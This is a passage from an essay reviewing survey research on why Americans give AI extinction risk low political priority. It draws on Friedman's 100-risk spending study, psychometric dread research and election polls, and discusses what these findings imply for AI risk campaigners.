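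Similarly, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that 183 Americans, on average, considered it more important to fund work against extinction than to fund other areas of government, including education and health care (5.43 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4). People seem to give preventing extinction a high priority when a survey focuses on it, but a low one when it is among eight goals, which is closer to the choice voters face in an election.

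### Why believers choose something else

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect of AI on their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Echelon's poll gives this view some support. It found that 43% of voters expected AI to do humanity more harm than good, but only 30% expected it to make their own lives worse, and 25% expected it to have no effect on their lives. Voters also feel strongly about AI projects near their homes. In the same poll, 62% opposed an AI data centre in their community, slightly more than the 57% who opposed a nuclear power plant.

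A personal stake in AI is not enough to make most people name it as a top-two issue, though. Even if everyone who did name it came from the 30% who expected to be worse off, they would be only about one in seven of that group.

Competition from the cost of living seems to explain little of AI's low ranking. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue in a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the midterms. Energy prices had risen by about a fifth in a year. But if the cost of living were removed from Echelon's list and its votes went to the other issues in proportion to their current support, AI would rise only from 4% to about 5%. Removing jobs and the economy as well would bring it to 6%, still behind corruption, democracy, immigration, health care and crime. Coleman and colleagues'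 participants also ranked extinction sixth in March 2024, well before the 2026 rise in energy prices.

Economic answers may also hide some concern about AI, because a voter who fears losing a job to AI can reasonably answer "jobs and the economy". Blue Rose found that 79% of Americans worried that government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 56% worried that AI would cost them or a relative a job within the next year. The second figure needs some discounting, because only 52% worried about a job loss in the family for any reason. As with extinction, mentioning AI seems to create some of the worry.

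AI may rank low because people see nothing that government could do about it, although most don't think this about extinction in general. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of their first American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, and 67% of a later sample agreed that society could reduce it meaningfully. Participants rated governments as the most able to help and ordinary citizens as the least. But it is easier to believe that some action would work than to know which one, and voters may also doubt that any candidate would take it. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of US adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. People have a good reason to vote on something else if they want AI under control but see no party offering that. This could explain part of AI's weakness in election polls, but not the ranking of eight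 goals, which had nothing to do with parties.

The effect of distance in time is harder to test, because none of these surveys varied only the date of the danger. People may well discount a catastrophe they expect in 2080, but distance can't be the only reason AI ranks low, because it also ranks low when voters are free to think of its present effects on work, schools and electricity bills.

Coleman and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not examine rigorously, that people feel a stronger obligation to those suffering now than to the future of humanity. A voter who felt that way could expect extinction, believe that government could prevent it, and still put health care first.

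## Do people give higher priority to risks they believe are more harmful?

Americans want government to spend more on risks they believe are more harmful, but only modestly so. In Jeffrey Friedman's survey of 100 risks, people's judgements about victims and about government's duty predicted their spending priorities better than their beliefs about which risks do the most damage. The finding is strong for familiar dangers such as car accidents and terrorism. It applies less directly to AI, partly because Friedman asked about damage in the previous year.

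### Factual error and value judgement

The US government spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning does. Many scholars think such mismatches arise because news coverage and mental shortcuts lead voters to overestimate some dangers and overlook others. Friedman points out that this explanation holds only if people are wrong about how much harm risks cause and their beliefs about harm strongly influence what they want government to do.

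He proposes that value judgements explain people's priorities instead. A voter may know that motorcycles kill far more Americans than terrorists do and still put terrorism first, because motorcyclists accept the danger and the victims of terrorism don't. Better figures would give this voter no reason to reconsider, though they might change the priorities of a voter who had the numbers wrong.

Reason's *'Fairness' Outweighs Objective Data When Americans Evaluate Risks* offers only an anecdote about one failed attempt to change minds with numbers. The journalist who wrote it had assumed that people would calm down about terrorism once they learned how few people it kills, and was puzzled when they didn't. Friedman's study largely explained why.

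### How Friedman ran the survey

The survey company Qualtrics asked 3,000 American adults the questions online between 28 June and 16 July 2017. Friedman chose 69 of the 100 risks because each had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. The other 31 were catastrophic risks and natural disasters, which he took from earlier reviews of the subject. These included AI, nuclear war, nanotechnology and extraterrestrials.

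For each pair of risks, respondents judged one of nine qualities:

- **Priority:** which risk the federal government should spend more money in total to reduce
- **Extra spending:** which risk should get an additional $1 billion
- **Harm:** which caused more harm to Americans last year
- **Mortality:** which killed more Americans last year
- **Unfairness:** which is more unfair to the people it harms
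- **Responsibility:** which the federal government bears more responsibility for reducing
- **Disaster potential:** which could cause more harm in a particularly disastrous year
- **Long-term growth:** which is more likely to get worse
- **Worry:** which worries the respondent more

Each person made 60 comparisons in four sets of 15, with one randomly chosen quality per set. Each person therefore judged at most four of the nine qualities, and a risk's scores combine many people's answers. College graduates and Democrats made up a larger share of the sample than of the country. Friedman weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results were the same without the weights.

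Across the 100 risks, the scores for total spending and for spending an extra $1 billion were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). This counts against the objection that people give terrorism a high priority because they think heavy spending keeps the death toll low. If that were the reason, they might see little need for extra spending.

### What people knew about death tolls

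Respondents had a fairly good idea of which risks kill more people. Perceived and actual mortality had a correlation of 0.82, and people picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Friedman found no detectable difference by party or college education. Answers about harm and answers about deaths had a correlation of 0.94, so "harm" in this survey means something close to "deaths".

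Terrorism ranked 51st for mortality, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for spending. Air pollution, an even better example, was the only risk that people misjudged in most comparisons. They ranked it 63rd for mortality, although it kills an estimated 200,000 Americans a year, the sixth-highest toll on the list. Yet they ranked it sixth for spending, giving it high priority without knowing how deadly it was.

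Older research suggests that people's knowledge of risks is less accurate. According to *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, people typically overestimate rare causes of death, such as homicide and natural disasters, and underestimate common ones, such as diabetes and strokes. Friedman's rankings show some of the same bias. Respondents ranked homicide ninth for mortality when it was 28th, and strokes 17th when they were seventh.

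These findings are compatible, because people can get the order of two risks right while getting their sizes badly wrong. Suppose a man thinks that terrorists kill 2,000 Americans a year and car accidents kill 20,000. He has the order right, but terrorists killed an average of only about 14 Americans a year between 2004 and 2013. His mistake may make him keener on fighting terrorism. But if he wants to spend more on that than on road safety, the mistake can't fully explain why, since he believes car accidents kill ten times as many people.

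In *Engaging with Comparative Risk Appraisals*, Rocks, Schubert and colleagues (2017) also found that people judge risks sensibly when they compare them. They asked 2,065 people in England about 12 environmental risks, including flooding and foot and mouth disease. Participants' ranking resembled an earlier one by government experts when they could see all 12 risks at once and adjust their ratings, but not when they assessed each risk separately. Participants had just read a short description of each risk, so the study is better evidence that people can use information about risks than that they already have it.

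### Which judgements predict spending priorities

Friedman then used regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best predicts another score. With harm as the only predictor, his results give this formula:

priority = 0.24 + 0.52 × harm

This accounts for about a third of the variation in priority across the 100 risks. It does badly on terrorism, which had a harm score of 0.48. The formula predicts a priority of 0.49, but the actual score was 0.80. Adding people's judgements of unfairness and responsibility gives a much better formula:

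priority = −0.07 + 0.29 × harm + 0.48 × unfairness + 0.37 × responsibility

This model accounts for 83% of the variation in priority. Terrorism scored 0.84 for unfairness and 0.85 for responsibility, which raises its predicted priority to 0.79, almost exactly its actual priority.

Friedman's main model also includes long-term growth, disaster potential and worry, plus small adjustments for five types of risk, such as health risks and natural disasters. It accounts for 88% of the variation:

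priority = −0.10 + 0.11 × harm + 0.41 × unfairness + 0.34 × responsibility + 0.18 × long-term growth − 0.10 × disaster potential + 0.21 × worry + adjustment for type of risk

| Quality | Coefficient | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Unfairness | 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.64 | below 0.001 |
| Responsibility | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.49 | below 0.001 |
| Long-term growth | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.35 | 0.03 |
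| Disaster potential | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Worry | 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

Each coefficient shows how much priority differs between two risks that differ on one quality and match on all the others. A risk that people see as 0.10 more harmful than another, on the scale from 0 to 1, tends to have a priority score about 0.01 higher, which means it is chosen in about one more spending comparison per hundred. The same difference in unfairness is associated with being chosen about four more times per hundred, in responsibility with three or four, and in long-term growth with about two.

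The p-value of 0.07 for harm means that if harm had no relation to priority after adjusting for the other qualities, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so this model leaves some doubt about whether harm matters at all. Chance could also easily have produced the coefficients for worry and disaster potential, which the model can't estimate precisely because their scores are strongly correlated (0.82). The minus sign on disaster potential is therefore not good evidence that people neglect potential disasters.

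Friedman included an adjustment for existential risks, meaning those that could do permanent, severe damage to humanity. The adjustment was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, so people gave existential risks no more priority than their other scores would predict.

### Why harm may matter more than 0.11 suggests

Harm has a weight of 0.29 in the model with three predictors, a result very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The weight falls to 0.11 when Friedman adds worry, disaster potential and long-term growth, all of which tend to be higher for risks that people consider harmful. Which figure is the better guide depends on why those qualities go together. If believing that a risk is harmful makes people worry, and worry makes them want government to act, then the 0.11 figure leaves out part of the belief's effect, because it compares only risks that worry people equally.

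An earlier study fits the campaigners' idea that belief leads to worry and worry to demands for action. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2000) surveyed 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 people without that expertise. The people who wanted more action on risks were largely those who worried more, and worry depended largely on how probable they thought the risks were. Worry and perceived probability also largely determined which risks each person most wanted action on. The experts judged the risks less probable than the others did. These results suggest a larger role for factual beliefs than Friedman's do.

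Worry was also the best single predictor of priority in Friedman's survey, with a correlation of 0.84, slightly ahead of unfairness at 0.82. But worry correlated more strongly with unfairness (0.80) than with harm (0.62). People may worry about terrorism largely because they find it outrageous, in which case their worry would reflect a value judgement as well as a belief about danger.

The coefficients also understate harm relative to unfairness, because the 100 risks differ more in perceived harm than in perceived unfairness. The correlations Friedman published can be used to compare the three predictors by how much priority changes with a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each. On this scale, the weights in the three-predictor model are roughly 0.32 for harm, 0.42 for unfairness and 0.40 for responsibility, so harm still comes last, but by much less.

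The same correlations show how much the predictors overlap. Unfairness and responsibility alone account for about 75% of the variation in priority, and adding harm raises this by only eight or nine percentage points. Harm, disaster potential and long-term growth alone account for about 60%. Beliefs about danger therefore predict priority quite well when they include future danger, but less well than the two value judgements.

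### What held across parties and education

Friedman repeated the main analysis for 15 groups, dividing respondents by party, gender, race, education, scientific knowledge and ideology. Unfairness and responsibility were the two strongest predictors in every group except independents, for whom worry was stronger than unfairness. Harm was a statistically significant predictor in only one group, people who scored above average on a short science test. Even in that group, its coefficient was about a quarter of the combined coefficients for unfairness and responsibility.

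These checks are less conclusive than the number of groups suggests. Each group's scores come from a fraction of the answers, so they contain more random error, which makes a weak relationship easier to miss. Friedman tested directly whether Republicans gave harm a different weight than independents did and found no significant difference. But the margin of error was larger than the estimated weight of harm itself, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference between the two groups.

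The parties disagreed about particular risks. Friedman found that Democrats ranked climate change sixth for spending and Republicans ranked it 69th, and the parties' rankings of a risk differed by 12 places on average. Rankings also differed by race. White respondents ranked lethal force by police 59th for unfairness and 58th for spending, while non-white respondents ranked it 15th for unfairness and sixth for spending. Both groups gave it a spending priority in line with how unfair they thought it was. They seem to have disagreed much more about how unfair the risk was to its victims than about how much unfairness should affect spending.

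### Where AI ranked

AI ranked 88th of the 100 risks for spending priority and near the bottom on almost every other measure. The table compares its ranks with those of four other catastrophic hazards, with 1 as the highest rank.

| Quality | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change | Asteroid collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 88 | 21 | 37 | 38 | 97 |
| Harm | 95 | 96 | 88 | 79 | 100 |
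| Mortality | 96 | 98 | 82 | 89 | 99 |
| Unfairness | 93 | 11 | 15 | 78 | 94 |
| Responsibility | 69 | 1 | 19 | 28 | 83 |
| Disaster potential | 97 | 5 | 22 | 61 | 85 |
| Long-term growth | 75 | 31 | 37 | 11 | 99 |
| Worry | 90 | 7 | 23 | 46 | 95 |

AI had a priority score of 0.26, meaning it lost about three in four spending comparisons, and ranked between benign tumours and nanotechnology. Given the survey's margin of error, its true rank could be from the mid-80s to the mid-90s, but it was clearly far below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. AI did little better when risks were ranked for an extra $1 billion, coming 86th.

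Nuclear war is the most useful comparison with AI. Respondents thought it had done about as little harm as AI in the previous year (harm scores of 0.15 and 0.17), yet it ranked 67 places higher for spending. A danger evidently doesn't need recent victims to become a high priority. But we can't tell from this comparison what made the difference, because respondents saw the two risks differently in several other ways. They thought nuclear war was far more unfair to its victims, more clearly the government's job to prevent, and able to do far more damage in a disastrous year. They also worried about it much more.

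Climate change ranked almost as high as pandemics for spending, despite scoring much lower for unfairness. Only ten risks scored higher for long-term growth. Expecting a problem to get worse may partly make up for a lack of obvious innocent victims. However, the parties disagreed so much about climate change that its average rank doesn't reflect how either party ranked it.

### Last year's harm and future harm

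Respondents ranked AI 95th for harm, and they were right to put it near the bottom, since Friedman found no recorded deaths from AI. But Ruth, who thinks AI could be deadlier than road accidents in the long run, would have given the same answer.

The biggest obstacle to applying the study to AI campaigns is that its harm question did not measure people's beliefs about the future, which campaigners who warn of extinction want to change. Friedman's evidence counts more directly against a campaign that tells people how many Americans a familiar risk already kills.

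Disaster potential and long-term growth come closer to what AI campaigners have in mind. Both had a correlation of 0.74 with priority, compared with 0.58 for harm. In a second analysis, Friedman used the individual spending comparisons instead of one average score per risk, and allowed for differences in how groups of respondents saw each risk. The coefficients are on a different scale from those above, so they should be compared only with one another:

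| Quality | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Unfairness | 1.16 |
| Responsibility | 0.97 |
| Worry | 0.81 |
| Disaster potential | 0.58 |
| Long-term growth | 0.43 |
| Harm | 0.34 |

All six were statistically significant. Disaster potential, which had seemed not to matter in the main model, now had a larger weight than harm. If these relationships are causal, a campaign that convinced people that AI could do enormous damage and that the risk was getting worse might raise AI's priority more than the 0.11 for harm suggests.

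Friedman had expected future harm to influence people's priorities less than value judgements did, because few growing risks could catch up with the deadliest ones. Cancer, for example, kills about as many Americans every year as have died in all of the country's foreign wars, so even a major war would rarely match it. This reasoning holds for most of his 100 risks but not for extinction, which would kill more people than all the others combined.

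Ratings of disaster potential are a poor measure of how bad a catastrophe could get. Respondents ranked heart disease first and asteroid collision 85th, even though heart disease kills several hundred thousand Americans a year and a large enough asteroid could kill every American. People must have been considering how likely each disaster was, or imagining an ordinary bad year. AI's rank of 97th could therefore mean that people thought an AI disaster was unlikely, thought it would be mild, or had never considered one.

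### Correlation and cause

Friedman states that his results are correlational. He compared 100 risks at one moment and did not change anyone's beliefs to see whether their priorities followed. A campaigner needs to know how the same person's priorities differ before and after hearing the message. Even if people give only slightly higher priority to risks they believe are more harmful, they could still react strongly on learning that one risk is far worse than they had thought.

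Friedman's survey can't show whether the people who considered AI harmful were the ones who wanted to spend money on it. Friedman assigned qualities and pairs at random, so only about 25 of the 3,000 respondents would have judged both AI's harm and its spending priority. Jain asked the same voters both kinds of question in a 2026 poll, and those who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to name AI as a top issue. That result supports Friedman's doubts, though neither the poll nor the survey was an experiment.

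People's priorities might also influence their judgements of harm, unfairness and responsibility. Friedman has a good argument against this for harm. If people had adjusted their beliefs about harm to justify what they wanted to spend, those beliefs would have been less accurate and more closely tied to their priorities than they were. The argument doesn't work for unfairness or responsibility, because no official statistics exist to check those judgements against. He accepts that voters may use them to justify policies they favour for other reasons.

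Saying that government has a duty to reduce a risk sounds a lot like saying that it should spend money on it. If respondents treated the two questions as the same, we could learn little from the strong relationship between their answers. But respondents did distinguish between them for some risks. Nuclear war ranked first for responsibility but only 21st for spending, and naval warfare ranked 22nd for responsibility but 76th for spending.

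### Dangers that nobody has experienced

Friedman expected people to be well informed about risks because they see them in daily life. People have good reason to learn what might kill them, they can ask a doctor, and most know someone who has had cancer or been in a car accident. He contrasts this with areas of politics where citizens depend on the media and political elites and, he thinks, are easier to mislead.

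AI extinction belongs with the second group, because people can't learn about it from experience or from their doctors. By Friedman's reasoning, people should be less accurate about AI than about cancer, and factual error may explain more of AI's low priority. The accuracy he found for AI in 2017 doesn't contradict this, since respondents only had to know that AI hadn't killed many people yet.

Lack of experience doesn't always make people underestimate a danger. In the English survey, Rocks and colleagues found that participants knew less about engineered nanomaterials than about any of the other 11 risks. Yet after reading the descriptions, they thought nanomaterials were more likely than flooding or poor air quality to affect them personally in the next 12 to 18 months. People who have no experience of a risk may rely heavily on what they have just been told about it.

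Coleman and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether people are mistaken about extinction. The median American in their study put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% median in a survey of 80 specialists that they cite. If those figures are right, ordinary people don't need a campaign to raise their estimate to the experts' level. About two-thirds of the participants also said that extinction would be bad, so for most of them indifference can't explain why prevention ranks low.

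But the close match may be partly luck, since a short lesson in expected value lowered people's estimates. In an earlier study that the team cites, only 3% of people thought humanity would end within 100 years. People who give such different answers probably don't have a settled belief for a campaign to correct. The specialists also disagree widely among themselves, so their figure isn't a known fact like the number of stroke deaths. An estimate for all causes combined also doesn't show whether the public underestimates AI in particular.

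AI has changed more since 2017 than most of the other risks on Friedman's list. His respondents answered more than five years before ChatGPT came out. He counted 1,061 American newspaper articles from the two years before the survey that mentioned both AI and the word "risk", less than half the average for the 100 risks and about a tenth of the figure for terrorism. Many respondents may have barely heard of the danger they were judging. AI's rank of 88th is a useful starting point for measuring change, but it is not a good guide to what Americans think in late 2026. Friedman made his data and code public, so anyone can check his calculations, but updating the ranks would require a new survey.

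### What people think government can achieve

Voters may also give a risk low priority because they think nothing is likely to reduce it. Friedman left this out of his model. He argues that asking which spending is most "cost-effective" is close to asking which spending people prefer, because voters disagree about what counts as a good result. The omission matters for AI and asteroids because few people could name a programme that the money would pay for.

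Friedman's main caveat is that public education could still change Americans' priorities if it gave them better information about policies. They may know which risks kill the most people and still know little about what policies cost or what they can achieve.

Coleman and colleagues describe several doubts of this kind about extinction. People who agree that the risk can be reduced may still think the reduction would be tiny. Others may think humanity is bound to die out eventually, so prevention would only delay extinction. The researchers did not measure how common these views are.

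## Does dread push a risk up the public's list?

People tend to judge the hazards they dread as riskier, and in the early studies they also wanted those hazards regulated more strictly. Dread seems to matter less when people decide where government should spend money. Part of its influence may come from people's belief that someone else has imposed the danger on them, which is close to what Friedman measured as unfairness. Most people find AI unfamiliar, but there is little evidence that they dread it as they dread nuclear power.

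### How psychologists map hazards

Cars kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tried to explain such reactions by asking people what each hazard is like as well as how risky it is. This method is called the psychometric approach. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon, and their husbands. They rated 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales:

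- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well scientists know it
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged the answers, which gave each hazard nine scores. Many of the qualities were correlated. For example, hazards that scientists understood poorly were usually also poorly understood by the people exposed to them. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for such overlaps. Each quality gets a loading between −1 and 1, which shows how closely it follows a dimension. The researchers could then combine a hazard's nine scores into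 a position on each dimension, like coordinates on a map.

Two dimensions captured 80% of the variation in the ratings. One was unfamiliarity, which was high for new hazards that people understood poorly and that had delayed effects. The other was mostly about lethality. Its loading was 0.91 for fatal mishaps and only 0.60 for gut dread, and the researchers first called it "severity". *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) drew on later studies in which this dimension, by then called dread, also included lack of control and an unequal spread of risks and benefits.

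### Nuclear power, X-rays and cars

In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions. X-rays also involve radiation, but participants found them more familiar, less catastrophic and less frightening. For *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The table gives the average ratings from the 2013 study.

| What a 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
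|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Death is delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Unknown to science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Gut dread | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Nuclear power still ranked first on the dread dimension but had fallen to tenth for unfamiliarity. Applying the study's loadings to these ratings puts X-rays among the less familiar technologies and slightly below average for dread. Cars come out as familiar and slightly above average for dread. People think about cars calmly, but the dread score is raised because crashes can be fatal and can kill several people at once. A high dread score therefore doesn't always mean people feel afraid.

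Dread and unfamiliarity together accounted for about 60% of the differences in perceived risk, which the study defined as the risk of dying. Perceived risk rose with dread but fell with unfamiliarity, so people may see an unfamiliar technology as fairly safe unless they also dread it.

### What averages can hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the early studies overstated how much dread explains because they analysed average ratings. When he analysed individuals' answers, psychometric qualities such as dread accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk.

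A simple calculation shows how averaging can do this. Suppose half the variation in people's ratings comes from differences between hazards that everyone sees, and half from personal quirks. Suppose also that the shared parts of the dread and risk ratings match perfectly and the quirks are unrelated. Dread would then explain 25% of the variation in individual ratings. If the ratings were averaged across 75 people, the quirks would largely cancel out, and dread would explain 97% of the variation in the averages.

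Both figures would be correct, but they measure different things. The averages help explain why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than X-rays. They are much less useful for predicting whether one person who dreads a hazard will rate it as riskier than her neighbour does, or whether frightening her would change her mind. The same caution applies to Friedman's model, which also relies on combined scores.

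Sjöberg also suspected that the standard scales left out something important, such as the feeling that a technology tampers with nature. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including AI, and found that the nine qualities predicted 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. Adding data on which words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91%, which gives some support to Sjöberg's general point that the scales miss part of what makes a hazard seem risky.

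The same study casts doubt on the two-dimensional map. A single dimension accounted for most of the overlap between the qualities and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. It included gut dread and lethality, but newness and being unknown to those exposed were also related to it, at least as strongly as to the second dimension. With only 30 hazards, dread and unfamiliarity may have looked more separate than they are.

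### Does AI inspire dread?

In 2017, Friedman's respondents ranked AI 90th for worry, near nanotechnology (97th) and high-energy physics experiments (98th). They seem to have regarded AI as one of several obscure technologies not worth worrying about, so obscurity alone evidently did not frighten people.

AI was still unfamiliar eight years later, at least compared with other digital threats. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, a psychometric study by Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), people considered AI the least familiar and most uncertain of these threats. Participants fell into four groups with different levels of dread and unfamiliarity, so an average doesn't describe everyone. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) similarly criticizes AI surveys in general for nearly always reporting population averages, which can miss groups that think about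 the risks quite differently. Comparing AI with other digital threats also can't show whether people dread it as much as nuclear war.

The evidence on dread is less direct. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. About 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Participants also rated 16 specific concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Autonomous weapons ranked sixth and the gradual loss of human control seventh, although the differences among the middle items were small.

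Two of the top three concerns about AI were things that already happen to ordinary people. Machines that kill without human oversight did not come first, although one would expect them to if dread were behind people's concern. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich found much the same in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities.

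Usefulness also seems to count for more than fear in people's overall opinion of AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that the general public perceived more risk than academic AI experts did, but still gave risk only about half as much weight as benefits when judging AI's value. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes the same pattern across a wide range of applications. People who dreaded AI as a whole would probably give its risks more weight. But someone can value AI in medicine and dread it in weapons, and an average over many uses would hide that.

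These studies suggest that people find AI unfamiliar and are concerned about it without dreading it much. Their views could change as AI becomes more familiar. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, lists familiarity among the main influences on how risky people think AI is, but finds little systematic research on how they form these views. Greater familiarity won't necessarily make people calmer about AI, since nuclear power became much more familiar between 1978 and 2013 and remained the most dreaded technology on the list.

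### Regulation and spending

Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation. In Friedman's data, worry did little to improve predictions of spending priorities once he had accounted for unfairness and responsibility. Nuclear war ranked seventh for worry but only 21st for spending.

Worry and dread are different, which is part of why these findings conflict less than they seem to. Friedman's respondents ranked car accidents tenth for worry and nuclear meltdowns 29th. Four years earlier, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants had rated gut dread about twice as high for nuclear power as for cars. Ruth, the school bus driver, could worry about a crash every morning and almost never think about a meltdown, yet find the meltdown far more horrifying. Friedman's worry question probably measured everyday anxiety,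 which depends on how likely a danger seems, so his results are not a direct test of dread.

Even so, dread did not carry meltdowns far up the list. They ranked 49th for spending, one place below car accidents.

Regulation and spending are also different outcomes. A voter who dreads nuclear power can demand strict safety rules at the industry's expense, yet may see little reason to spend more federal money on the problem. With nuclear war, more spending could even seem dangerous. Friedman notes that people can believe government has a special duty to maintain nuclear defences and still want to cut the cost of the arsenal.

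Slovic's outcome may therefore be more relevant than Friedman's to AI campaigns, which mostly ask for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analyses a 2023 American survey, treats AI regulation as a range from voluntary slowdowns to outright bans. Most of these measures would require little visible public spending, so a person could support a ban and still rank AI far below health care. Dread could increase support for regulating AI without moving AI up people's list of priorities for government.

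The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety may also have weakened since the 1970s. In both psychometric studies, participants judged how many times safer each technology would have to be for its risk to be acceptable. In 1978 these judgements correlated with perceived risk at 0.66 and 0.75, depending on which questions participants had answered first. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant.

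That result is uncertain because the 2013 data cover only 30 technologies and are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. Some of the answers are also hard to believe. On average, participants wanted skiing to be between seven and twelve times safer but found the current risks of smoking and handguns roughly acceptable. They may have misunderstood the question, or the data may contain a mistake. The handgun figure could also be an average of strongly opposed views, with people who wanted guns to be much safer cancelling out those who would accept more risk.

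### Dread and unfairness

Dread may influence priorities by making a hazard seem unfair. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, Friedman asked respondents to justify their judgements. They tended to call a risk unfair when victims had little control over their exposure, when someone inflicted the harm deliberately, or when it caused extreme suffering. Lack of control is also a main component of dread. It came up again when respondents considered government's role, as they tended to hold government responsible for risks that citizens could not control on their own.

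If lack of control makes people see a hazard as unfair, Friedman's model will understate the effect of dread, because it holds unfairness constant. For nuclear war, Friedman's scores for harm, unfairness and responsibility predict a spending score of 0.63, close to the actual 0.66, so the result can be explained without a separate contribution from fear. But fear might have helped produce the high scores for unfairness and responsibility, and Friedman's correlations can't show whether it did.

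It may help to split dread into horror at the scale of a disaster and a sense that people have no choice about facing it. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) retested the nine qualities and found that catastrophe, fatality and gut dread consistently went together. For half of the risks, however, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate dimension.

The first part is closer to disaster potential, which was a weaker predictor of priority in Friedman's survey, and the second is closer to unfairness. If the split is real, a campaign may raise the priority of AI risk less by stressing how many people AI could kill than by stressing that nobody agreed to the risk. None of these studies tested that directly.

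### Dangers without images or past disasters

Psychologists have also identified mental shortcuts that distort people's estimates of the size of a risk and could make a danger like AI takeover feel unreal. Correcting the distortion would raise AI's priority only to the extent that the priority people give it depends on how much harm they think it could do.

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a hazard by whether it feels good or bad. Someone who likes a technology tends to think it both useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it tends to think it useless and dangerous. Studies of several technologies have found this pattern, and Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that people who see more social value in AI also tend to see less social risk in it. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship across their 30 technologies, but different people rated the risks and the benefits, so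 the study could not detect a link between one person's two judgments.

A danger that brings no image to mind should arouse little feeling and so seem small. People may instead judge the danger from AI by how they feel about the AI they already use, in which case satisfied chatbot users would find warnings of extinction hard to take seriously. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent AI users were more concerned, which fits poorly with this prediction, although their age may explain part of the difference.

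People using the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that this heuristic influenced their participants. They surveyed them in August 2013, weeks after an airliner crashed in San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. The 2013 participants rated both private flying and handguns about two points higher for killing many people at once than the 1978 participants did. The two samples also differed in other ways, so the news may not explain the higher ratings.

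Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so availability predicts that people will think one unlikely. It also predicts more concern about scams and fake videos, which fits the Clearer Thinking survey. But a danger can become easy to imagine before it has harmed anyone. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein cite recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms, as a hazard too new to have a record of accidents. It still alarmed the public in the 1970s, after scientists said it might create dangerous new microbes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the experiments. Repeated discussion by credible experts can apparently have the same effect as a past disaster, at least for a while and in one city.

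People are also insensitive to differences between large death tolls. The first few deaths in a disaster have a strong emotional effect, but each additional death adds less, and people may feel hardly any difference between one million deaths and eight billion. A campaign that has already convinced people that AI could kill millions might therefore gain little by telling them it could kill everyone. Coleman and colleagues made the scale more obvious by asking about the loss of a single city as a comparison, but this hardly changed how people in their experiment divided resources.

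## Do views of victims and of government's duty decide the ranking?

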